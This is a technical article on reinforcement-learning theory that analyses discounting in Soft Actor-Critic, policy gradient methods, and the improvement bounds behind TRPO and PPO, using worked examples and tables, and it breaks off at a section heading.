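The equation has no discount factor. For tasks without an end, the paper introduces $\gamma$ to keep the sum finite, and puts the resulting objective in the appendix because it is "more involved".

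### What the theorem covers

The theorem is about soft policy iteration, the idealised algorithm that SAC approximates. It uses soft values, which include the entropy bonuses as well as the rewards, and which are discounted:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R_t + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s, A_t = a], \qquad V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a) - \alpha\log\pi(a|s)].$$

The algorithm alternates between two steps. The evaluation step starts from any table of values and repeatedly replaces each entry with the right-hand side of the first equation. Every round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the table converges to the soft values of the current policy. The improvement step then takes the Boltzmann distribution, which gives each action a probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$, as a target. In each state it picks, from a permitted set of policies, the one with the smallest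 reverse KL divergence from this target. (The reverse KL divergence measures how far the policy is from the target, averaged over the policy's own actions.)

Minimising this divergence is the same as maximising the average of $Q_{\text{old}} - \alpha\log\pi$. The old policy is a candidate and scores $V_{\text{old}}(s)$, so the new policy scores at least that much in every state. Applying this inequality repeatedly in the equation for $Q_{\text{old}}$ replaces the old policy with the new one, one step at a time, and gives $Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) \le Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)$ for every state and action. Since the values never decrease from one policy to the next and are bounded, they converge. Haarnoja and colleagues conclude that the final policy has soft values at least as high as those of any other permitted policy, from every state and action.

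The paper proves the improvement lemma for discounted soft values, which add up to $J_{\text{ent}}$ only when $\gamma = 1$. However, it introduces the lemma as a result about $J_{\text{ent}}$, and its experiments use $\gamma = 0.99$.

### The formula in the appendix

Haarnoja and colleagues begin the appendix by noting that policy gradient methods usually discount the rewards but not the states, and therefore do not optimise the discounted objective. (They add that these methods optimise average reward instead, which is more than Thomas, whom they cite, established.) They then define the objective that discounting does optimise, in their view, as

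$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{l=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{l-t}\,\mathbb{E}\left[r(S_t,A_t)+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|S_t)) \mid S_t,A_t\right]\right].$$

The reward and entropy in the inner sum are indexed by $t$ but should be indexed by $l$. As printed, they are the same for every $l$, so the inner sum is a geometric series and the whole expression equals the undiscounted objective divided by $1-\gamma$. But the sentence below the formula describes discounted reward and entropy at future states, which requires $l$.

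Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) printed the same incorrect formula a year before SAC, in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*. A few lines later they rewrote it as a sum of soft action values and entropies over the visited states, which is correct only with $l$. The follow-up to the first SAC paper, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), repeats the formula with $t$. *Generalizing soft actor-critic algorithms to discrete action spaces* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses $l$ in the reward but still has $t$ in the entropy term.

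With the index corrected and the entropy left out for simplicity, the double-sum objective is

$$J_\Sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\sum_{l=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{l-t}R_l\right].$$

For each step of the episode, the objective takes the discounted sum of the rewards from that step on, then adds these sums with equal weight.

### Later rewards count more

The reward at step $l$ appears in the sum that starts at step 0, in the one that starts at step 1, and so on up to the one that starts at step $l$. Swapping the order of summation collects these appearances:

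$$J_\Sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{l=0}^{\infty}R_l\sum_{t=0}^{l}\gamma^{l-t}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{l=0}^{\infty}\frac{1-\gamma^{l+1}}{1-\gamma}\,R_l\right].$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, the objectives weight a reward as follows:

| Step of the reward | Discounted | Undiscounted | Double sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 0.39 | 1 | 6.5 |
| 49 | 0.006 | 1 | 9.9 |

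An objective that adds up the discounted returns from every time step gives later rewards more weight, up to a limit of $1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the last reward of a 1,000-step episode counts about 100 times as much as the first.

Splitting the weight into its two parts shows how the double sum relates to the standard objectives in episodic tasks:

$$J_\Sigma = \frac{J - \gamma J_\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

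The discounted objective enters the double sum with a minus sign, so if two policies have the same total reward, the double sum is higher for the one with the lower discounted return, whose rewards come later. The double sum can also rank policies differently from both standard objectives. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at step 0 is worth more than a reward of 0.2 at step 9 with or without discounting, but the double sum is 1 for the first and 1.3 for the second. It is hard to think of an episodic task for which this ranking would be desirable.

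### A delayed reward

Nota and Thomas use a small task to illustrate the short-sightedness of discounting, and it also separates the double sum from the theorem. The agent makes one decision that matters. With probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$ it chooses $a_1$ and receives $+1$ at step 0, and otherwise it receives $+2$ at step 2. With $\gamma = 1/2$ and no entropy bonus, the objectives are:

| Objective | Value | Best policy |
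|---|---|---|
| Discounted | $0.5 + 0.5p$ | $p = 1$ |
| Undiscounted | $2 - p$ | $p = 0$ |
| Double sum | $3.5 - 2.5p$ | $p = 0$ |

Nota and Thomas give the first two values. The third follows from the weight formula, which gives step 2 a weight of $(1 - 1/8)/(1/2) = 1.75$, so the delayed reward is worth 3.5. The best policy for the discounted objective is the worst for the double sum.

Learning with discounted values drives $p$ to 1. The exact policy gradient update without the outer factor is $0.5\,p(1-p)$, which is always positive, while the gradient of the double sum is $-2.5\,p(1-p)$. The update therefore lowers the objective it supposedly optimises. Soft policy iteration does no better by this measure. It compares a value of 1 for $a_1$ with $2\gamma^2 = 0.5$ for $a_2$ and, if only the entropy of this decision counts, sets $p = \sigma(0.5/\alpha)$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, this gives $p =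 99.3\%$, whereas $J_{\text{ent}}$ is highest when $p$ is about 0.005%.

The theorem is still correct. At $p = 1$ every state's value is at least as high as at $p = 0$, but the sum of the values along the agent's path is lower because the path is shorter. The slow route passes through three states with values 0.5, 1 and 2, which add up to 3.5. The fast route ends after the first state, so its sum is that state's value, 1.

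This is a problem for an argument in the 2024 paper on discrete actions. Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to zero, replace the Boltzmann target with the highest-valued action, and claim to prove that this step improves the policy with respect to the double sum. Their lemma shows only that no action value falls. In the delayed-reward task, a single exact step from $p = 0$ to $p = 1$ satisfies the lemma but lowers the double sum from 3.5 to 1. The error did not harm their algorithm, because the training procedure uses the action values and never computes the double sum. The algorithm scored 1.088 on a benchmark of 26 Atari games, where 1 is human level.

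### Endless tasks and the average reward

A more basic defect of the double sum is that in an endless task it can diverge for any $\gamma$, even though Haarnoja and colleagues introduced $\gamma$ to keep the total finite. If the reward is 1 at every step, each inner sum equals $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the outer sum adds up infinitely many of them.

Dividing by the number of steps repairs this. The inner sum that starts at step $t$ has expected value $\mathbb{E}[V(S_t)]$, where $V$ is again the ordinary discounted value, and for bounded rewards

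$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\mathbb{E}[V(S_t)] = \frac{\rho}{1-\gamma},$$

because all but the earliest rewards have a weight close to $1/(1-\gamma)$. This factor is the same for every policy, so the per-step double sum ranks policies by their average reward $\rho$, whatever the value of $\gamma$.

Thomas's formula for the gradient of the average reward rests on the same identity. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, explain it by imagining that the agent starts in a state drawn from its long-run distribution. Every later state then has the same distribution, so the expected reward is $\rho$ at every step and the expected discounted sum is a constant times $\rho$. The same holds for any other discounting scheme whose weights have a finite sum, which excludes hyperbolic discounting because its weights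 fall too slowly.

So in continuing tasks the appendix formula, once averaged, describes a sensible goal. But an algorithm that improves discounted values does not always pursue this goal, as an example from Naik and colleagues shows. In one state the agent can go left for an immediate reward of $+1$ or right for a reward of $+2$ after five steps, and every other state offers only one action. Assume that both routes take equally long to return to the choice and that the delayed reward is discounted by $\gamma^5$. Going right then earns twice as much per step, but an agent that acts greedily on discounted values goes left whenever $\gamma$ is below about 0.87.

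At such a $\gamma$, the policy of going left has values at least as high as the policy of going right in every state, including those on the right-hand route. Its average value is still lower because the agent never visits the most valuable states, which are those just before the $+2$. The improvement theorem compares two policies state by state and doesn't account for where each policy spends its time, which also affects the average reward. Thomas found that the natural actor-critics were missing the term for this effect.

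One way to avoid this mismatch is to start with the average-reward objective. *RVI-SAC* (2024) defines a soft average reward, which includes the entropy bonus, and soft action values, which add up how far each later reward exceeds this average. It uses these to prove a soft improvement theorem for the average-reward objective. Adamczyk and colleagues also prove one. The theorem then matches the stated objective, though an algorithm in practice still has to approximate the theorem's steps.

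### From soft policy iteration to the running algorithm

SAC works well in practice. In the first paper's simulated control tasks, it roughly matched the other methods on the easier ones and clearly beat them on the harder ones. In the second paper, a four-legged robot learned to walk in about two hours of real-world training. The simulated scores are plain sums of rewards, earned by taking the mean action instead of a random one, and Haarnoja and colleagues point out that this differs from the objective SAC optimises. The theorem can explain little of this performance, because the code departs from soft policy iteration in several ways.

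The theorem requires a finite number of actions, but SAC is designed for continuous ones, such as the forces at a robot's joints. The convergence proof for the evaluation step relies on bounded entropy, which a finite set of actions guarantees. Over continuous actions, the entropy of a Gaussian falls without limit as it narrows, so the proof no longer applies as written. This is probably the easiest gap to close. Haarnoja and colleagues had already proved the improvement step for continuous actions in 2017, assuming bounded values and a policy that matches the Boltzmann distribution exactly. SAC's policy, a Gaussian squeezed into a fixed interval, generally cannot match that distribution.

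Exact evaluation is the next thing to go. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the guaranteed rate of convergence requires about 460 rounds over the whole table to reduce the error by a factor of 100. SAC instead takes one gradient step on 256 stored transitions for each step in the environment, and then updates the policy with whatever values the critic has. If no critic value is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the improvement inequality in each state can fail by up to $2\varepsilon$. Adding up these shortfalls over all later steps gives

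$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) \ge Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) - \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ the last term is $198\varepsilon$, so with a critic accurate to within 0.1 everywhere, the remaining guarantee is only that the loss is at most about 20. This is a weak guarantee, although the actual loss may be far smaller.

The proof of the improvement step relies on choosing the policy separately in each state, which neural networks do not allow. Haarnoja and colleagues overstate their result when they write that their method converges to the best policy in a given class "regardless of the policy parameterization". Suppose that two states each lead back to themselves, that $a_1$ gives a reward of 1 in the first and $a_2$ gives a reward of 1 in the second, and that one parameter sets the probability of $a_1$ in both. The best probability is $\sigma(1/\alpha)$ for the first state and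 $\sigma(-1/\alpha)$ for the second. No policy in this class is best from both states, so the best policy described in the theorem does not exist. Naik and colleagues make the same point about discounted control in general, where comparing policies state by state gives only a partial order, and this order usually has no best element once the policy class is limited.

A weaker result survives. Chan, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization*, prove that the policy improves if the reverse KL divergence falls on average under a certain weighting of the states, even if it rises in some of them. (For the forward KL divergence, which averages over the target's actions, they give a counterexample in which reducing it is not enough.) The weighting matters, as the substitution argument from the theorem's proof shows. Let $K_{\text{old}}(s)$ and $K_{\text{new}}(s)$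 be the reverse KL divergences of the old and new policies from the Boltzmann distribution for $Q_{\text{old}}$. Then

$$V_{\text{new}}(s_0) - V_{\text{old}}(s_0) = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(K_{\text{old}}(S_t) - K_{\text{new}}(S_t)\big)\right],$$

where the expectation runs over the states that the new policy visits from $s_0$. The outer discount factor is back. If the divergence falls in every state, as in the tabular theorem, the weights make no difference to the sign. If it falls in some states and rises in others, they decide whether the policy gets better or worse.

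SAC samples states from a replay buffer of up to a million past transitions. The buffer reflects how often older policies visited each state, without the factor $\gamma^t$. Suppose an update lowers the divergence by 0.1 in one state and raises it by 0.3 in another, and the buffer contains these states in a ratio of 9 to 1. The average divergence in the buffer falls by 0.06, so SAC's policy loss improves. If the new policy's discounted visits are split evenly between the two states, the average weighted by those visits rises by 0.1, and the soft return falls. Chan and colleagues regard most policy gradient methods in use as approximate policy iteration, citing incorrect state weighting and errors in the critic. Nota and Thomas note that their theorem, which does not cover replay, leaves open whether SAC optimises average reward.

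The last approximation in the original algorithm is in the critic's targets. In the second version of SAC, the target for a stored transition is the reward plus $\gamma$ times the soft value of the next state, estimated from a single sampled action. The sample enters linearly, so its noise averages out. SAC also trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, a deliberate bias to counteract overestimation. If each critic errs by $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and independently of the other, the lower estimate is 0.5 too low on average. The estimates in the target come from a copy of the critics, whose weights move 0.5% of the way towards the current weights at each update. This is temporal-difference learning with neural networks and data from other policies, a combination that has no general guarantee of convergence, so the critic may never converge to the values of the current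 policy or of any other.

In the second version, Haarnoja and colleagues also adjust the temperature $\alpha$ during training, because a poorly chosen temperature can badly hurt performance. The algorithm raises or lowers $\alpha$ to bring the policy's entropy to a target, for example $-6$ for a simulated runner with six action dimensions. They derive the rule from an undiscounted problem of fixed length with a separate temperature for every step, and then use a single temperature for all steps. The convergence theorem, however, assumes that $\alpha$ is constant. Changing $\alpha$ changes the soft values, so a policy that is an improvement at one temperature can be worse than its predecessor at the next.

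## Which guarantees survive the omitted discount

Policy gradient methods lose their general convergence guarantee when they omit the outer discount factor, but weaker guarantees hold under extra conditions. Most of these guarantees require a tabular policy or a discount factor close to 1, and how close it must be depends on episode length.

### Raising the discount factor during training

As shown earlier, the undiscounted gradient equals the practical update $F_\gamma$ plus a term from the derivative of the state weights. Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, treats the missing term as an error and bounds it. The only part of the weights that depends on the policy carries a factor of $1-\gamma$, so

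$$F_\gamma(\theta) = \nabla J(\theta) - (1-\gamma)\sum_s V(s)\,\nabla\sum_{t\ge 1}\Pr(S_t = s).$$

If episodes last at most $T$ steps, there are finitely many states and actions, and $\nabla\log\pi$ is bounded, then the sum after the factor is also bounded. The error is therefore at most a constant times $1-\gamma$.

At a fixed $\gamma$ this error persists, so Nota lets $\gamma$ rise while the step size falls. If update $i$ has step size $\alpha_i$ and discount $\gamma_i$, the extra condition is

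$$1-\gamma_i \le \alpha_i / c$$

for some positive constant $c$. The error is then at most proportional to the step size, so its effect on $J$ in a single update is at most proportional to $\alpha_i^2$. These effects have a finite sum, just like the smoothness errors in the proof of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, and the usual conclusion follows: $J$ converges and its gradient goes to zero.

The condition sets a minimum speed for the increase in $\gamma$, although the paper describes the increase as slow. With $\alpha_i = 1/i$ and $c = 0.01$, $\gamma$ must be at least 0.99 by update 10,000 and at least 0.9999 by update 1,000,000. In the limit the discount disappears, and so does the reduction in variance that is the usual reason for discounting.

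The theorem usefully allows shared parameters, but it covers only exact expected updates. It also assumes that $\nabla\log\pi$ is bounded, which Nota concedes is rarely true of neural networks. The paper's closing remarks refer to convergence to the optimal policy, but the theorem shows only that the gradient vanishes.

The size of the error matters more to anyone who trains at a fixed $\gamma$. Nota's constant is deliberately crude and grows exponentially with $T$, but a calculation shows when the factor $1-\gamma$ helps. If no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size, then $(1-\gamma)|V(s)|$ is at most $(1-\gamma^T)R_{\max}$. For $T = 1{,}000$, this bound is practically the same at $\gamma = 0.99$ as at $\gamma = 0$, where it equals $R_{\max}$. It falls to $0.63\,R_{\max}$ at 0.999 and to $0.095\,R_{\max}$ at 0.9999. So a discount of 0.99 is close to 1 in this sense only if episodes are much shorter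 than 100 steps.

The long version of the worst-policy task, in which 1,000 steps separate the second decision from its payoff, behaves this way. The practical update still points in the wrong direction at $\gamma = 0.99$ and changes sign at about $\gamma = 0.9954$. Its coefficient on $p(1-p)$ is $+71.5$ at $\gamma = 0.999$ and $+179$ at $\gamma = 0.9999$, compared with 198 for the undiscounted gradient.

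### Discounting as a device in long episodes

The goal in *Theoretical Guarantees of Fictitious Discount Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2021) is the mean reward per step over an episode of exactly $H$ steps. The discount is "fictitious" because it is part of the algorithm but not the goal. Guo, Hu and Zhang keep $\gamma$ fixed during training at $1 - H^{-\sigma}$, for some $\sigma$ between 0 and 1, and compare REINFORCE with and without the outer factor.

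For each version, they bound the gap between the best achievable mean reward and that of the best policy found during training. The bound is the sum of a part that shrinks as training continues and a bias that remains however long training lasts. The leading term of the bias is of order $H^{-\sigma/2} = \sqrt{1-\gamma}$ without the outer factor and $H^{-\sigma} = 1-\gamma$ with it. If $H = 10{,}000$ and $\sigma = 1/2$, then $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the two terms are 0.1 and 0.01, before multiplication by constants that depend on the task.

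The difference comes from the proofs. The version without the outer factor approximately follows the gradient of the average reward, with an error of order $1-\gamma$. Its proof needs a regularisation term strong enough to cover this error, and the required strength grows with the square root of the error. The version with the outer factor follows the gradient of the discounted objective almost exactly, so the main error is the difference between the discounted objective and the average reward, which is of order $1-\gamma$.

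Guo and colleagues take this as evidence for the outer factor. It is limited evidence, because both results are upper bounds and a larger upper bound does not imply a larger error. Their formulas for the required number of updates also favour omitting the factor. With everything else fixed and logarithms ignored, that number grows like $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$ without the factor and like $(1-\gamma)^{-14}$ with it.

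The proof makes strong assumptions. The policy is tabular, every state has a positive probability of being the starting state, and under every policy the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The last assumption rules out terminal states and irrevocable decisions, so an "episode" here is a stretch of a continuing task. In such a task the starting state soon has little effect on which state the agent is in, which is why the discounted, average and finite-horizon objectives nearly agree. The version without the outer factor must also exclude a fixed fraction of steps at the end of each episode from its updates, because the returns from those steps are cut short.

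### Separate parameters for every state

With a tabular policy, the weights on the states matter much less. *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2021) studies updates with arbitrary non-negative state weights $w(s)$, which include both the discounted gradient and the version without the outer discount factor. The argument uses the advantage $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, the amount by which an action's expected return exceeds the policy's average in that state.

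In a tabular softmax policy, each action in each state has its own parameter, and the action probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these parameters. The update adds $\eta\,w(s)\,\pi(a|s)\,A(s,a)$ to the parameter for action $a$ in state $s$, where $\eta$ is the step size. This raises the parameters of better-than-average actions and lowers those of worse-than-average ones. The old advantages average zero under the old policy, so under the new policy their average is at least zero in every state. The change in return can then be computed from the identity

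$$J_\gamma(\pi') - J_\gamma(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t A_\pi(S_t,A_t)\right],$$

where $\pi'$ is the new policy and $A_\pi$ is the advantage under the old one. Every term on the right has a non-negative average, so the discounted return cannot fall from any starting state. This holds for any step size and any weights, which affect only how fast each state's policy improves.

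The policy can still fail to reach the optimum if some state receives too little weight. Laroche and Tachet des Combes prove that values, when computed exactly, converge to the optimum if the weights times step sizes sum to infinity in every state. If a better action remained in the limit, each update would gain at least an amount proportional to the weight, so the total gain would be infinite, but values are bounded. The condition is also necessary for a general guarantee, because if the total weight is finite, one can choose rewards so small that the updates combined never reach the optimum.

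Neither the exact gradient nor the practical update satisfies this condition automatically. An agent that learns early to avoid a state stops visiting it, and may never discover that a different action there would have earned more reward.

In a version revised in October 2026, Wang and colleagues close this gap for the practical update by making assumptions about the task. In episodic tasks, they assume that every non-terminal state has a positive starting probability and that every policy eventually reaches the terminal state. If a state starts 1% of episodes and the proof's bound on expected episode length is 50 steps, that state receives at least 0.02% of all visits under every policy. Its weights therefore sum to infinity for any constant step size. In continuing tasks, they assume that the agent keeps returning to every state under every policy, which also makes the weights sum to infinity.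 In both settings, the discounted return then converges to the best possible value, even though the update is not the gradient of that return.

Many tasks begin in one state or a small set of states, so this theorem does not cover them. The assumption is sufficient but may not be necessary in a given task. The result also applies only to the discounted return.

### When the omission speeds up learning

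The revised paper also compares the speed of the two updates. Let $\mu(s)$ be the share of all visits that go to state $s$ under the optimal policy, and let $\mu_\gamma(s)$ be the same share when a visit at step $t$ counts as $\gamma^t$ visits. The practical update weights states by $\mu$ and the exact one by $\mu_\gamma$, each computed for the current policy during training. Wang and colleagues prove that for tabular softmax policies with a unique best action in every state, both errors eventually shrink like a constant divided by the number of updates, and

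$$\frac{\text{error of the practical update}}{\text{error of the exact update}} \;\to\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_s \frac{\mu_\gamma(s)}{\mu(s)},$$

where $n$ is the number of non-terminal states and the error is the shortfall in discounted return.

The case of two actions per state shows why. Suppose one action in state $s$ is worse than the other by $\delta$ and has a small probability $p$. Each update raises the log-odds of the better action by about $2\eta w(s)\delta p$. The odds are about $1/p$, so they grow by about $2\eta w(s)\delta$ per update, and after $k$ updates $p$ is about $1/(2\eta w(s)\delta k)$. The loss in discounted return is proportional to $\mu_\gamma(s)\,\delta\,p$. When we substitute for $p$, $\delta$ cancels and the loss is proportional to $\frac{\mu_\gamma(s)}{w(s)}\cdot\frac{1}{2\eta k}$. The ratio $\mu_\gamma(s)/w(s)$ is 1 in every state for the exact update and $\mu_\gamma(s)/\mu(s)$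 for the practical one.

Wang and colleagues test the formula on a continuing task with two states and $\gamma = 0.7$. Actions have no effect on the transitions, and in the long run the agent spends 80% of its time in state 1 and 20% in state 2. The discounted shares depend on where it starts:

| Probability of starting in state 1 | Discounted shares | Undiscounted shares | Ratio in each state | Mean ratio |
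|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.92, 0.08 | 0.80, 0.20 | 1.15, 0.40 | 0.775 |
| 0.01 | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.38, 3.49 | 1.936 |

In the first row, the practical update's final error is 22.5% smaller than the exact update's. The exact update gives state 2 only 8% of the weight and learns slowly there, so the practical update's extra visits to that state reduce its error. In the second row, state 2 matters most to the discounted objective, but the practical update gives it only a fifth of the weight, so the practical update's error is almost twice as large as the exact update's. The measured error ratios approached the predicted ones in both cases.

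The exact gradient is therefore not the fastest direction, even for its own objective. Minimising the sum of $\mu_\gamma(s)/w(s)$ over weights that add up to 1 gives weights proportional to $\sqrt{\mu_\gamma(s)}$. In the first row these weights are 0.77 and 0.23, which happen to be very close to the undiscounted shares.

The comparison assumes that both updates use the same step size after their weights are scaled to add up to 1. Since the error is inversely proportional to the step size, a step 1.94 times larger would cancel the disadvantage in the second row. Without the scaling, when each update is a sum over a whole episode, the practical update gives every state at least as much weight as the exact update does. By the same formula, it is then never slower in the long run, because its steps are longer. This may explain some of its reputation for fast learning, though the theorem covers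 only the final phase of training with exact values.

### Policies with shared parameters

For general policies, Wang and colleagues bound the distance between the practical and exact directions, again with the state weights scaled to add up to 1. If the derivatives of the action probabilities are bounded, this distance is at most $\varepsilon_\gamma$, a constant times $1-\gamma$. The practical direction therefore still points uphill wherever the exact gradient is longer than $\varepsilon_\gamma$. If the objective is smooth and the step sizes are small enough and sum to infinity, the squared length of the gradient keeps returning to values near or below $\varepsilon_\gamma^2$, which is of order $(1-\gamma)^2$. An earlier version of the paper gave a weaker bound for continuing tasks, of order $1-\gamma$.

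The theorem does not ensure that the gradient stays small or that the final policy is good. The bound's constant can also be large. In a task whose longest possible episode is 1,000 steps, the bound on the total difference between the two sets of state weights is at least $2{,}000(1-\gamma)$. Two distributions cannot differ by more than 2 in this measure, so the bound is uninformative until $\gamma$ exceeds 0.999. The same threshold, where $1-\gamma$ is about one over the episode length, appeared in the analysis of Nota's error term.

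These results are consistent with the worst-policy example of Nota and Thomas, which has one shared parameter and $\gamma = 0$. The tabular theorems do not apply to it because improving the second decision worsens the first. Giving every state a small starting probability would not help, since the updates would keep the same signs. The bound for general policies applies, but it permits a large error at $\gamma = 0$. The example also satisfies the bound's conclusion, because the exact discounted gradient is $2p(1-p)$, which goes to zero as the agent approaches the worst policy.

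Sharing parameters across states doesn't always make the practical update fail. Wang and colleagues give a gridworld example in which a single parameter controls the agent's preferred directions in every cell, and the practical update reaches the best policy in this restricted class faster than the exact update does. Laroche and Tachet des Combes acknowledge that the worst-policy example also applies to their updates when several states look alike to the agent. They conjecture that neural networks are expressive enough to avoid the problem, but leave the proof to future work. The conjecture is plausible for a network that can easily tell the relevant states apart, but networks are useful largely because what they learn in one state carries over to others.

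### The improvement bound behind TRPO and PPO

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) rests on a different kind of guarantee. Instead of following a gradient with small steps, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, look for a lower bound on the return of a new policy that they can compute from data on the old one. They start from the identity for the change in return given above. It requires the states that the new policy will visit, which are not yet known, so they substitute the old policy's states and subtract a penalty for the substitution:

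$$J_\gamma(\pi') \ge J_\gamma(\pi) + \sum_s N_\gamma(s)\sum_a \pi'(a|s)A_\pi(s,a) - \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s \mathrm{KL}(s).$$

Here $N_\gamma(s)$ is the expected number of discounted visits to $s$ under the old policy, $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage, and $\mathrm{KL}(s)$ is the KL divergence of the new action probabilities in state $s$ from the old ones. The first two terms on the right form the surrogate objective. If the new policy is the same as the old one, the right-hand side equals the old return. Choosing the policy that maximises the right-hand side therefore never lowers the return if the advantages are exact.

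The guarantee is valid, but the penalty is enormous. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a largest advantage of 1 and a largest KL divergence of 0.01, it is

$$\frac{4 \times 1 \times 0.99}{0.01^2} \times 0.01 = 396.$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can have a discounted return above 100, so the bound allows a drop from the best possible return to the worst.

A small KL divergence limits how much probability can move towards better actions, and so how much the surrogate can gain. Pinsker's inequality, which limits differences in probability by the square root of the KL divergence, then implies that the bound can certify an improvement only if the largest KL divergence is below $(1-\gamma)^2/(8\gamma^2)$. This threshold applies for any new policy and any size of advantages, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ it is about 0.000013. For an agent that chooses between two actions with equal probability, a KL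 divergence of 0.01 allows a change from 50% to 57%, while one of 0.000013 allows a change to only 50.25%.

The problem remains without the discount. Zhang and colleagues extend the bound to $\gamma = 1$, replacing $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ with the square of the longest expected episode length. For 1,000 steps and otherwise the same numbers, the penalty is 40,000, which exceeds the largest possible return of 1,000.

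### From the bound to the code

Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical penalty would make steps very small. They replace it with a fixed limit on the KL divergence. They also apply this limit to the average over visited states instead of the maximum over all states, because a separate constraint for every state is impractical. An average limit of 0.01 permits a KL divergence of 1 in a state that receives 1% of the visits, if the policy stays the same elsewhere. In that state, the probability of an action could fall from 50% to 3.5% in a single update. In their experiments, the average worked about as well as the maximum, and TRPO tended to improve steadily. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later gave the average constraint a theoretical basis by proving a bound on how much performance can fall in one update. The bound depends on the size of the trust region and does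 not guarantee improvement.

PPO drops the constraint and changes the surrogate. For each sampled action, it multiplies the ratio of the new probability to the old one by the estimated advantage. Once the ratio leaves a chosen range in the direction that increases the objective, the objective becomes flat for that sample. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) describes this clipping as removing the incentive to move the ratio further. The sample then stops contributing to the gradient, so it does not move the ratio back toward the range, and updates from other samples can move it further away because they change the same parameters.

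The clipped objective, which the paper calls a lower bound, is a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate, not on the new policy's true return. The surrogate can exceed that return, so the clipped objective can too. Even when the probability ratio stays inside the clipping range, the policy change can be far larger than the theorem covers. With a range of 0.8 to 1.2, an action's probability can rise from 50% to 60%. This gives a KL divergence of 0.02, about 1,600 times the largest value at which the TRPO bound can guarantee anything.

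Sampling states without discounting causes an error that remains however small the step, whereas the errors from clipping and from averaging the KL divergence vanish as the step shrinks. The surrogate in the theorem uses discounted visits, but TRPO's standard sampling method runs the old policy and includes every state and action along the way, without discounting. PPO does the same. At the old policy, the theorem's surrogate has the same gradient as $J_\gamma$, so a small enough step that raises one also raises the other. With undiscounted visits, the surrogate's gradient there is proportional to $F_\gamma$ instead. In the worst-policy task, every step along this gradient lowers the discounted return, however narrow the trust region. A tabular policy avoids this problem for the reason given above.

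### Proofs about PPO itself

Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyse PPO directly as approximate gradient ascent in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*. They bound the average squared gradient during training, with a learned critic and repeated use of each batch. Part of the bound stays positive however long training continues. This part has separate terms for the reuse of a finite batch, for the drift of the policy away from the one that collected the data, and for clipping. The clipping term is proportional to $\kappa(1+1/\delta)^2$, where $\kappa$ is the limit on the average KL divergence and $\delta$ is the clipping range. A narrower range therefore makes the bound larger at a fixed $\kappa$, although Su, Liu and colleagues point out that the actual bias need not follow the bound.

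The constants can again make the bound too large to be informative. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps, $\kappa = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.2$, and advantages and $\nabla\log\pi$ have size at most 1. Su and colleagues compute the squared gradient for the return per step, so it cannot exceed 1 in this case. The drift and clipping terms alone add about 350 to the bound, almost all of it from drift. The bound would be informative only if the limit on the KL divergence were below about 0.00003. Su and colleagues call their constants conservative and state that the guarantees do not cover unrestricted neural PPO.

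*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), which is about the later stages of training language models, proves that a simplified PPO reaches the best policy in a certain class. In that proof, a KL penalty keeps the probability ratios so close to 1 that clipping never takes effect. The guarantee therefore does not show that clipping adds any benefit, as the paper notes.

*An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* sets aside the connection with TRPO as heuristic and shows that PPO's direction differs from the true gradient by at most a constant times the distance the parameters have moved since the last data collection. The first step on each batch is therefore an exact gradient step in expectation, and later steps become gradually less reliable.

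Like that proof, the analysis by Su and colleagues keeps the factor $\gamma^t$. According to the approximate-ascent paper, its theory works equally well with $\gamma = 1$, which removes the discount from the advantages as well as from the state weights. The usual form of PPO discounts only the advantages, so neither version covers it. Its first step on a new batch already contains the error of order $1-\gamma$ that Nota and Wang and colleagues bound, and collecting fresh data does not remove it.

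## What experiments show about restoring the discount

The guarantees are too weak to settle whether the missing factor $\gamma^t$ matters in practice for neural networks at common discount factors. Several groups have restored the factor and compared scores. Restoring it hurt more often than it helped on ordinary benchmarks, but it helped greatly when early and late rewards conflicted. Most of this evidence dates from 2021 to 2023. The October 2026 revision by Wang and colleagues adds experiments on much smaller tasks.

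### PPO with the factor restored

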